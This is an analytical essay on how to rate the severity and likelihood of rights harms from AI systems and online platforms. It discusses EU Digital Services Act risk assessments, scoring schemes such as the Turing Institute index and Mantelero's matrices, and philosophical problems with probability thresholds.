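Each wrongful rejection has a victim, but in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case in which no single act does. A thousand torturers each press a button. Each press raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together the presses leave all the victims in agony. An assessor who treated each press as a separate event would have to rate its severity negligible, so even at the highest likelihood each would score only 5 × 1 = 5, which is green. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. For an assessor, the corresponding event is the whole set of presses.

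The European Commission's dispute with TikTok raises a similar issue. On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about the app's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user has engaged with. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can harm users when the repeated videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said they had deliberately examined videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. They analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They said that a single video could look harmless, but that hundreds or thousands of the same kind damage people's well-being.

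The event has to be a sequence of videos, because an assessment that takes one video as the event would miss this harm. TikTok does discuss repeated exposure in its 2025 risk assessment. But *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. TikTok rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as "likely", and the residual risk as medium. To support the residual risk rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Its safeguard against repetition works on videos that it doesn't remove, so the removals are evidence about a different event from repeated exposure.

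Other harms fall on institutions. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals and harm to groups from societal harm, which sets back an interest of society as a whole, such as democracy or the rule of law. Suppose judges rely on a model to draft their rulings, and every litigant gets a tolerable result. Over ten years, the judges might still lose the habit of reasoning for themselves. An assessor who counted each wronged litigant as one event would record no events.

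### Why adding up is not enough

The obvious way to account for diffuse harm is to add up the small harms and enter the total as severity, which is how hazard A got its red rating. Some adding up is necessary, because otherwise an assessor couldn't distinguish 4,000 wrongful rejections from four.

Simply adding up harms has well-known difficulties, though. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful shocks, during a World Cup match. Rescuing the technician at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Most people think the rescue can't wait, however many viewers there are, because no viewer suffers anything comparable. An assessor who adds up the harms must conclude that the rescue should wait if the audience is large enough. A risk register scored the same way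 could rank a slow web page with a billion visitors above a death.

Adding up harms can also understate the total. Addition works only if each contribution has a fixed size, but the five-hundredth video about self-loathing may do far more damage than the first. If an assessor rates each video separately at zero, the total is also zero. The problem is worse in the judges' case, because the harm to the institution isn't made up of harms to litigants.

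Some philosophers, such as Alex Voorhoeve in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), take a middle position, roughly that smaller harms should count against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison with it. On that view, 4,000 wrongful rejections are much worse than four, but weighing them against a life requires a further argument. Scoring hazard A at severity 4, the same as a death, skips that argument. An assessor can leave the question open by recording the number of people affected separately from the harm to the worst-off person, much as human rights practice separates scope from scale.

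### What the platforms reported

Companies have had to make these choices in several years of published assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Act's risk rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" of their design and use, including negative effects on fundamental rights, and take effective measures against them. The second annual overview by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, drew on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines.

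Under the Act's preamble, companies should consider severity and probability, but in the first round they had no formal guidance from the Commission on how to do so. Each largely used its own method and reported few metrics, according to KGI's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a brief from a Georgetown University institute. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares the methods in the social media companies' 2024 reports. Snapchat used three levels of severity, Pinterest four and Meta five, while Google gave no scale. TikTok counted the number of people affected under severity and "historical volume" under probability, so a widespread harm could raise both scores.

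Companies also differed in how finely they divided their risks. Pinterest gave the spread of illegal content a single rating, medium before safeguards and low after them. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material, hate speech and intellectual property breaches separately, at tiers 5, 4 and 2 before safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* counts 122 separately rated risks in a Facebook assessment. Dividing risks finely lets readers see which ones are most serious, but it could also split one serious problem into many entries that each look small.

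TikTok went to the other extreme by giving all fundamental rights a single rating. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. According to ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, TikTok's 2025 report rates the residual risk to these rights as a group "medium". The report names five rights as the most relevant but gives no severity or likelihood for any of them. That "medium" could reflect a grave danger to privacy and a slight one to free expression, or the reverse.

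X sorts its residual risks into three tiers but doesn't disclose the thresholds between them, so an outsider can't tell how close a risk was to the tier above. None of the reports on the five platforms covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. ECNL did find the later reports better organised, and all the platforms except YouTube now have a section on fundamental rights. Its main complaint is that the reports are too vague to show how the companies identified each risk or rated its severity and likelihood. It also wants the companies to report which harms occurred, not just which might. ECNL is an advocacy group and judged the reports against its own recommendations, but anyone can check whether a report discloses its thresholds.

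### What appeals can and cannot measure

ECNL used the companies' separate transparency reports to find out what had actually happened. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok received over 3 million complaints and reinstated about 1.3 million items, or 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. ECNL criticises both companies for not discussing these figures in their risk assessments.

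Neither percentage is an overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal mistaken decisions than correct ones. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts, of which 1%, or 100,000, are mistakes. If users appeal half of the mistaken removals and 0.5% of the correct ones, the platform receives 99,500 appeals and should grant about half of them, even though 99% of its removals were correct. TikTok's two figures could therefore both be true. ECNL says it doesn't know whether automated systems made the decisions that users appealed.

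X makes the opposite mistake. Users appealed about 2% of the posts that X labelled to restrict their reach, and X overturned 1% of those appeals, which it presents as roughly 99% accuracy. Nobody reviewed the other 98% of labelled posts on appeal, so the appeals don't show how many of those were labelled wrongly. Instagram is more careful. It reports the share of automated removals that it later restores, but states that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". ECNL objects that Instagram doesn't explain why it would restore a post that it was right to remove.

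The number of reversals is more informative than the percentage. Even if some of YouTube's 247,357 reversals did not correct errors, YouTube almost certainly restricts many users wrongly in any six-month period. An assessor who treated those wrongful restrictions together as one event would have to enter the highest likelihood, whatever the error rate per decision.

### How the companies and the Commission have responded

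The companies do explain their procedures. Google's assessment (Google, 2025), which includes YouTube, sets out six steps, from classifying risks to reporting results. YouTube also says it checked its list of risks against every article of the Charter, but ECNL found no published details of that check.

When the Board's first overview appeared in November 2025, the Commission considered the platforms' risk management generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The second overview does not assess anyone's compliance and, by its own terms, gives no guidance on how to comply. It notes that a risk of violating a right differs from an actual violation, and that the risk alone obliges a company to act. This partly answers ECNL, since a company can't wait for proof of harm, but it doesn't excuse leaving out harm that has already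 occurred.

The Commission has since become much more critical. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of such advertisements and billions of impressions, where an impression is one appearance of an advertisement on someone's screen. Here too the choice of unit matters. If one impression in a million led to a theft, the probability per impression would be negligible, but every billion impressions would lead to a thousand thefts.

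Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). TikTok had not commented on the November findings when Martin's article appeared, but it had called an earlier set, about addictive design, "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). None of these findings is final, and both companies can still contest the evidence.

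### What to write down

An assessor can't avoid choosing an event, but can make the choice visible. For hazard A, the entry in the register might read:

- **Event:** the tool rejects an applicant because of a characteristic such as disability.
- **Exposed population:** 2 million applicants, of whom 100,000 are disabled.
- **Period:** one year.
- **Result per disabled applicant:** 4%, score 8, amber.
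- **Result for the whole population:** about 4,000 people wronged, score 20, red.

The entry should also give the size of the audit behind the figures, so that readers can distinguish zero cases in 100 applications from zero in 100,000. For a harm that builds up, such as a run of similar videos, the entry should specify how many videos over how many days count as one event. A harm to an institution may have no exposed population to list, in which case describing the damage in a sentence is more honest than inventing a headcount.

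A manager who sees two results may be tempted to act on the milder one. The acceptance criterion should therefore specify which result it applies to, and the organisation should decide this before anyone calculates a score.

Outsiders can check such an entry only if they can obtain it. The Commission relied on a general presumption that it did not have to disclose one platform's risk assessment report. The European Ombudsman found that this was maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the document individually, aiming to grant the widest possible access.

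## Scoring how severe a rights violation is

The severity rating in the register entry for hazard A, the hiring tool, is still a guess. The entry rates one wrongful rejection as a minor harm (severity 2) because the severity scale in the example grid has no better fit. The scale's upper categories refer to deaths and the collapse of a national service, and a rejected applicant suffers no injury. If severity meant injury alone, a wrongful rejection would be negligible (severity 1), and even 4,000 a year, a near certainty (likelihood 5), would score only 5 × 1 = 5, which is green.

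Human rights specialists use a different definition of severity, which comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles in June 2011. They don't legally bind companies, but later methods for assessing how AI affects people's rights borrow from them.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

The Principles divide severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how hard it would be to return the victims to their previous position or an equivalent one). A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that would become irreversible if it waited.

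In product safety, severity usually describes what happens to one injured person. The categories in the US military standard, for example, run from an injury that causes no lost working days to death or permanent total disability. Safety engineers therefore consider permanence too, but they measure gravity by damage to the body, and the number of victims has little effect on the category. Under the Guiding Principles, gravity depends on what the victim can no longer do or enjoy, and the number of victims is part of severity.

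For hazard A, the scale is the loss of a chance at a job because of a disability. The scope is about 4,000 people a year. The harm is hard to remedy because the employer soon fills the vacancy and most victims never learn they have grounds to complain.

The Principles don't include a formula for combining the three parts. According to the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the Principles, an impact can be severe because of one part alone. Torture, for example, is severe even when there is only one victim, so an assessor who averaged the three parts would misapply the Principles.

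### A violation or an amount of harm

To grade "scale", an assessor must decide what to measure. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes two traditions. In the rights-based approach, a lawyer gives a yes-or-no answer to whether someone violated a right. In the harm-based approach, a risk manager asks what damage might follow and how bad and how probable it would be.

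Suppose the hiring tool rejects two applicants because they are disabled. One would have got the job, and the other would have reached the interview but lost to a stronger candidate. In the harm-based approach, the first applicant has lost a salary and the second almost nothing, whereas in the rights-based approach the employer has wronged both in the same way.

EU discrimination law supports the second view. In the 2008 *Feryn* case, an employer said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The EU's Court of Justice found direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, so an assessor who waited for measurable harm would have missed the violation.

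The harm-based approach is more practical, because an assessor can list recognised kinds of damage and estimate how often each occurs. But as Malgieri and Santos argue, it works well only for financial and medical harm, which can be measured in units. It misses violations that leave the victim neither poorer nor sicker. The rights-based approach includes these violations, but if it records only whether a right was violated, a company that deletes a CV one day late is scored the same as a state that wrongly imprisons someone for a year, and an assessor can't rate severity.

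EU legislators haven't chosen between assessing harm and assessing effects on rights. The AI Act defines risk in terms of "harm", but its Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the "impact on fundamental rights". The Digital Services Act refers to "negative effects", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, refers to risks to "rights and freedoms".

Two other legal scholars, Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, propose avoiding the problem by treating a risk to a right as uncertainty about whether a practice violates it. This suits new technologies on which no court has ruled. It is less useful for hazard A, where the violation is clear but its severity is uncertain.

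### Grading the interference

Malgieri and Santos start from the right but grade the "interference" with it, which is any effect on the right, from a trivial one up to a violation. In their privacy example, staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger there is worse, filming through a living-room window is worse still, and filming in the toilet is plainly a violation. People can rank these four acts without assigning any of them a quantity of damage.

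An assessor grades an interference by rating a list of parameters as low, medium or high. The parameters fall into three groups, shown here with the facts of hazard A.

| Group | What the assessor considers | Hazard A |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seriousness | How gravely laws and courts treat the breach; any duty of care; reversibility; duration; people involved; number of rules broken | EU law forbids disability discrimination in recruitment, and the tool repeats the breach all year |
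| Perception | How serious the breach seems to society, to the affected group and to individual victims | Unknown until someone asks disabled applicants |
| Consequences | Changes in victims' lives, including money and well-being; how many people; reversibility | Lost pay for some, little measurable loss for others |

This resolves the case of the two applicants, for whom the violation is equally serious in law but has different consequences. Malgieri and Santos treat a discriminatory hiring decision as irreversible regardless of its measurable effects, whereas a company that publishes a transparency report late can correct the breach. They leave out the wrongdoer's intentions, which affect the fine but not the severity of the interference.

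They acknowledge that some of the parameters are unreliable. The GDPR caps fines at €10 million for some breaches and €20 million for others, or at a share of turnover if that is higher, but these caps are an unreliable ranking of severity because legislators also set fines to deter. Counting broken rules can mislead too, because a company that fails to tell users they can withdraw consent breaches four GDPR provisions that all cover the same point.

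Including society's view among the perception parameters could also lower the grade in just the cases that rights exist for, because a majority may care little about a wrong done to an unpopular minority. Malgieri and Santos recommend asking the affected group separately, but this guards against the problem only if the assessor doesn't let the majority's view cancel out the group's answer.

They give no formula for an overall grade, because they think an assessor has to judge the interference as a whole. Two careful assessors could therefore read the same table and grade hazard A differently.

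### The Turing Institute's index

A formula would make such grades more consistent, and the Council of Europe once commissioned a proposal that contained one. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states. It wanted a version of human rights impact assessment, a procedure for finding and dealing with a project's harmful effects on people's rights, that would suit AI. (The AI Act's own version is called a fundamental rights impact assessment.) The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drafted the proposal. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, calculate a "risk index number" for each possible harm:

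Severity = gravity + people affected

Risk index number = severity + likelihood

Gravity runs from 1 for moderate or minor harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, which includes loss of life and loss of liberty. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The points for people affected come from four bands:

| People affected | Points |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 1 |
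| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 2 |

A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

In the proposal's sample report, discrimination has a gravity of 3, or "critical". The hiring tool affects 2 million applicants, which adds 2 points, and it is practically certain to wrong some of them, which adds 4. Hazard A therefore scores 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, which counts as very high. On the same facts, the five-by-five grid could rate it green.

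The 2 points are based on everyone the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as its developers hoped, not just the people it wrongs. A hiring tool that wronged 40 of its 2 million applicants would get the same 2 points as one that wronged 4,000. If the assessor counted only the 4,000 victims, hazard A would score 7.5, which is high rather than very high. An assessor who scored the 0.2% chance that a given applicant is wronged could call the harm unlikely and reach 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is moderate.

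Leslie and colleagues add the terms because they regard the categories as roughly logarithmic, which is a sound reason for adding. But the points then determine how many more people it takes to offset a lower level of gravity. Affecting ten times as many people adds half a point, and one step of gravity adds a whole point, so a harm one step less grave needs about a hundred times as many people to score the same. They say they gave gravity and likelihood double weight because both are essential to calculating risk. They don't derive the factor of a hundred, and using ten or a thousand instead would change how some harms rank.

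The bands also ignore large differences at both ends of the scale. One person and 10,000 people both get half a point, and 2 million people get the same number of points as the whole population of the EU. A minor harm can therefore never have a severity above 3, while a critical harm to a single person starts at 3.5. Some philosophers would welcome that limit because it prevents any number of small annoyances from outweighing a grave wrong, but here it results from where the top band happens to end.

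The text also contains an arithmetic error. It classes a serious and likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as high risk, but the formula gives a score of 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate under the thresholds.

The index is meant only for deciding how much consultation and further assessment a project needs, and even a low score has to be checked with experts and the people affected. Irremediability is assessed separately only at that later stage. In the index, it is part of the gravity scale, which describes catastrophic injuries as "irreversible", critical harms as "enduring" and serious harms as "temporary".

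### Mantelero's matrices

Real harms don't always come in those pairs. Losing a job interview, for example, is irreversible but not catastrophic. This is one of several criticisms by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he also objects to the fixed population bands. If a national health system's AI discriminates against everyone with a rare disease, and only 5,000 people have it, the bands give this harm the fewest possible points even though it affects the whole group.

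His own method uses matrices with words instead of numbers. For each right at stake, an assessor fills in three four-by-four grids whose levels run from low to very high:

- The severity grid combines gravity with the effort needed to overcome the harm and reverse it.
- The likelihood grid combines the probability of the harm with exposure, which is the share of the group at risk that the harm could reach.
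- The final grid combines severity and likelihood into a risk level for that right.

Experts judge gravity by reading the case law. They also design the grids for each case, because Mantelero thinks no fixed matrix could suit every use of AI. He prefers four levels to five so that assessors who are unsure can't default to a middle level. People from industry, government and data protection authorities tried the method at three workshops between 2022 and 2024, and he reports positive feedback. The feedback is some evidence that people can use the method, but it doesn't show that different teams would reach the same ratings.

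Two more invented cases, alongside hazard A, show how the two schemes treat grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. In the first, a parole tool assesses 50 prisoners and wrongly keeps all five who have epilepsy in prison for an extra year. In the second, a recruitment website deletes 2 million old applications one day later than the law allows. All three harms are practically certain. The levels for gravity and effort are illustrative because Mantelero leaves them to experts.

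| Harm | Turing index | Gravity and effort (Mantelero) | Exposure (Mantelero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole tool | 4 + 0.5 + 4 = 8.5, very high | very high, very high | 5 of 5, very high |
| Hazard A: hiring tool | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, very high | high, high | 4% of disabled applicants, low |
| Late deletion | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, high | low, low | everyone, very high |

In the Turing index, the hiring tool outranks the parole tool because of its larger population. Late deletion counts as high risk mainly because it is certain. If the extra year in prison were rated "possible", it would score 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5 and rank below late deletion.

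The parole tool ranks first on every input in Mantelero's method, and a slight harm stays slight however many people it reaches. But exposure is a percentage, so a small firm whose tool wrongs 4 of 100 disabled applicants gets the same rating as the provider of a national tool that wrongs 4,000 of 100,000. Both have an exposure of 4%. The method also counts the reach of a harm under likelihood, whereas the Guiding Principles count it under severity. A company that sorted hazards by his severity level alone would therefore ignore how many people they hurt.

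Shares also depend on how the assessor defines the group. Mantelero tells assessors to use the group at risk, which rules out the 0.2% figure for all applicants, but doesn't specify how finely to divide that group. Exposure might be far higher than 4% among blind applicants, for example, if the tool penalises the format their screen readers produce.

The number, 4,000, shows how much wrong the tool does, and the share, 4%, shows how heavily that wrong falls on the people exposed to it. Recording only the share can hide the scale of harm from a national system, and recording only the number can hide how heavily harm falls on a small minority.

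### What the Council of Europe adopted

The Council's finished guidance, HUDERIA, asks for both. It covers the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Committee of Ministers approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and a set of supporting materials on 25 February 2026. Neither is binding, even on states that have joined the Council's treaty on AI.

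HUDERIA keeps the familiar variables of scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope covers how many people are affected and how long the effects last, and assessors should also consider exposure, the proportion of a group that the system harms. The guidance includes questions about each variable. One question about scale is which groups would suffer the harm most acutely. On reversibility, HUDERIA notes that vulnerable people may need more help to recover from the same harm.

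The adopted method doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the answers, and it doesn't include the risk index number or its population bands. The public authority or project team may devise a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of qualitative rules. Whichever they choose may take into account grave effects on a few people as well as slight effects on many.

This freedom avoids the hidden exchange rate in the Turing index, but it leaves the problem to the user. One team could assess the hiring tool with the Turing index and another with Mantelero's grids. Both would be following the guidance, but they could disagree about whether the hiring tool or the parole tool needs attention first. The freedom also leaves room for risk hacking.

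### What providers and deployers could do

All of these schemes assume that the assessor can at least say which rights are at stake. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examined whether such assessors exist. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers conducted 38 semi-structured interviews with 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 people whose organisations did both, and 12 outside experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Researchers also gathered the views of 18 members of the public in interviews or small focus groups.

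None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Beyond privacy and discrimination, they rarely recognised which rights their systems could affect. No respondent in education mentioned the right to education, none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and none in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, one of the rights that hazard A puts at risk.

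Their safeguards were just as narrow. Many relied on a human to check the system's output, although people tend to trust such output too readily. Several of them asked for templates, training and help with detecting bias.

FRA acknowledges that its 38 interviews can't represent a whole industry. It had trouble finding willing participants, and those who agreed may have been more conscientious than those who refused. The interviews also took place before the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems applied, when many respondents were still waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since. Still, these organisations were far from ready to use Mantelero's grids, which require someone who can judge gravity from case law. They often hadn't even named the right at stake. A template listing the relevant rights for each sector would probably help them more than a better formula.

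### Whether courts already grade severity

A sceptic could object that better training would only make assessors more confident in meaningless scores, because rights have no common unit. No scale measures a lost interview, a leaked medical record and a year in prison the way degrees measure temperature. Mantelero accepts this, so he uses ordered words instead of numbers.

The usual answer is that courts regularly grade the seriousness of interferences. Under EU law, a state may limit a right only in proportion to its aim, so judges have to decide how serious the limitation is. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about communications data that Malgieri and Santos cite, the Court of Justice wrote of "measuring the seriousness of the interference". The grade can decide the case. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a law requiring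 companies to retain traffic and location data, and that even this aim couldn't justify retaining everyone's data indiscriminately. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), police wanted only the names and addresses linked to SIM cards used in a stolen phone. The Court found that this interference wasn't serious, so fighting ordinary crime could justify it.

These cases show that seriousness can be graded, but they offer much less support for a matrix. The judges used two grades, serious and not serious, and gave reasons for each, but didn't add or multiply the grades. They were also comparing an interference with its justification, whereas an assessor filling in a risk register has to compare different harms, such as a lost interview and a leaked medical record. And a court hears both sides, usually after the events, while a provider grades its own product in advance.

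Courts sometimes rank rights against each other. Malgieri and Santos note that the European Court of Human Rights has called the right to life and the ban on torture the "most fundamental provisions" of its convention. But this helps only at the top of the scale, and the convention contains no general ranking of rights.

Another objection is that severity depends on the victim. Suppose two job candidates lose the same interview, but one has savings and three other offers, while the other will lose a residence permit without a job by the end of the month. Courts can take such differences into account because they know who the victim is, and the European Court of Human Rights considers both the applicant's own perception and what is objectively at stake. An assessor has to score severity without knowing who the victims will be.

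Leslie and colleagues deal with this by always assuming the worst case. This is cautious, but a wrongful rejection could end in destitution or suicide, so a pessimistic enough assessor could rate any harm catastrophic, and the scale would no longer distinguish between harms. Two grades are more informative, one for a typical victim and one for the most vulnerable group that the assessor can realistically expect among the victims. For hazard A, these might be "high" and "very high".

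The objection to averaging across rights is the easiest to accept. Mantelero gives the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates but protects personal data well. No court would excuse the discrimination because of the data protection, but in an average the good score would offset the bad one. He finds the same fault in the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire for public bodies. By his count, questions about rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points in its raw impact score, so a system with the worst possible answers on rights could still get a modest total. TikTok's single "medium" rating for all fundamental rights has a similar effect.

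Mantelero would rate each right separately and plot the levels on a radial chart, so that a reader can see both a single extreme harm and a broad spread of moderate ones. An assessor still has to avoid counting one wrong several times. Hazard A affects non-discrimination, the right to work and perhaps data protection, but that doesn't make it three times as bad as a harm to one right, because the three ratings describe the same 4,000 people.

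### What a severity entry should contain

An assessor who took these points seriously would replace the "2" for hazard A with something like this:

| Field | Entry for hazard A |
|---|---|
| Rights | Non-discrimination; right to engage in work, rated separately |
| Scale, typical victim | High: loses a chance at a job because of a disability, which EU employment law forbids |
| Scale, most vulnerable group | Very high: applicants who would lose a residence permit or their home without work |
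| Scope | About 4,000 people a year, or 4% of disabled applicants |
| Irremediability | High: the vacancy closes and most victims never learn the reason |
| Basis | The statute and judgments relied on, the audit, and the disabled applicants consulted |

The last field matters because no one can challenge a grade that comes without reasons. A judge has to explain why an interference with a right is serious, and a provider can do the same in two sentences.

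Irremediability is the grade a provider can most easily improve. If the tool recorded why it rejected each person, and the employer told applicants how to ask for a human review before the vacancy closed, many of those wrongly rejected could still get their interview, even though the tool would make as many mistakes as before.

Some organisations will still need a single severity number to place a hazard on a grid. Averaging the fields would understate the harm to the five prisoners because there are so few of them. Taking the highest field would give 2 million late deletions the same score as a year's wrongful imprisonment. A reasonable compromise is to set the number by scale and let scope or irremediability raise it by at most one step. With four severity levels, the parole tool would get 4, hazard A would rise from 3 to 4, and the late deletion would rise from 1 to 2. This rule is also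 a value judgement, so the organisation should publish it and keep the full entry beside the number.

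## Deciding whether a low probability can excuse a rights violation

A careful severity grade doesn't protect a right if the assessor then multiplies it by a small likelihood. Suppose a parole tool has a 0.005% chance of wrongly keeping a given prisoner in jail for an extra year, and the assessor scores that year at severity 4, the same as a death. On the five-by-five grid, this risk scores 1 × 4 = 4, as does a 5% chance of a negligible inconvenience, so both are green.

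Two well-known accounts of rights are meant to rule out this kind of trade. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called them "trumps", which normally defeat the argument that a policy would make society better off overall. On either view, an official can't justify a wrongful year in prison by showing that the tool saves everyone else money.

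Minimising expected harm allows the same trade. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman sent in at once has a 90% chance of dying. If the managers release the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each have a 0.1% chance of dying. That is 0.9 expected deaths against 10, so minimising expected harm means sending him in. Hansson argues that a rational manager could refuse, because the choice would be unfair to one man and infringe his rights. About ten neighbours would die in his place, and they have rights too, so the example is not entirely one-sided. But it shows that adding up expected deaths leaves out who bears the risk.

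### Why nobody can ban all risk

A constraint that ignored probability would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian. Criminal courts would have to close, because any system that convicts the guilty will sometimes convict the innocent. The constraint would also ban every hiring tool that might discriminate, which would send employers back to human recruiters, who might discriminate too.

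The opposite rule, that a right counts only against acts certain to violate it, is no better. Huemer (2010, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*) points out that almost nothing is certain, so the right would almost never apply.

That leaves a limit somewhere in between. An organisation might rule out any act with more than a 5% probability of violating a right, whatever the benefits, and weigh the benefits of acts below that limit. It would then have to explain why the limit is 5% and not 3%. Nozick noticed that people who think stealing a penny violates a right recognise no minimum harm for a violation, which leaves them little basis for setting a minimum probability.

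In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a probability limit instead of picking one. In the paper's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If there was no promise, the game is better than painting. If p is the probability that the person promised, painting has a probability p of the best outcome, while the game has a probability 1 − p of a merely enjoyable one. Once p reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach the highest, so it is the clear choice however much the person likes the game. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but 50% is far too high for an assessor, because a tool that wronged 40% of disabled applicants would fall below it.

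### Two acts that pass and a pair that fails

Smith and Jackson (2006) make a more damaging argument against limits in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Suppose he may shoot a skier who is trying to kill, but must never shoot one who is oblivious. Each skier has a 4% chance of being oblivious, independently of the other.

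Under a 5% limit, the marksman may shoot either skier, since each has a 4% chance of being innocent. But he may not shoot both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. If each shot counted as a separate act, he could shoot both using two bullets. Hitting both with a single bullet would still exceed the limit, though, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters morally.

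A provider that approves systems one at a time is in the marksman's position. Twenty systems, each with an independent 4% chance of violating someone's rights, all pass a 5% limit, but the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. A provider could also get a risky product through by dividing it into modules and approving each one separately.

Applying the limit to the running total doesn't work either. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, or 0.005% for a 5% limit. Even courts this cautious would pass 5% in total after about 1,000 convictions and have to stop. If each jury kept its own total instead, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would. By the same logic, an established provider would face a stricter test than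 a newcomer selling an identical product.

### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply separately to each person who holds a right. On their view, the marksman may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because each faces a 4% risk of being wronged, which is below the 5% limit. The reply fits the idea that a right protects a particular person, who can object on their own behalf.

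Assessing each tool separately can miss the combined risk to one person. If a disabled jobseeker applies to 20 employers, and each employer's tool has an independent 4% chance of wrongly rejecting them, they have a 56% chance of at least one wrongful rejection, even though every tool passes.

The other gap is that a per-person limit favours spreading a risk over many people. In Huemer's example, with a limit of 10%, a soldier can end a just war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk.

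Hazard A, the hiring tool, is a milder case of the same kind. Each disabled applicant has a 4% chance of being wrongly rejected, so the tool passes a 5% limit even though it wrongs about 4,000 people a year, while a tool with a 6% chance of wronging its only disabled applicant would fail.

Smith and Jackson's argument therefore still holds against relying on any single probability limit. A per-person limit is still useful because it stops a provider from putting a large risk on a few people. But the provider also needs a running estimate of how many people all its approved systems will wrong. Expected numbers can be added without paradox, so ten systems that each wrong 400 people are as bad in this respect as one that wrongs 4,000.

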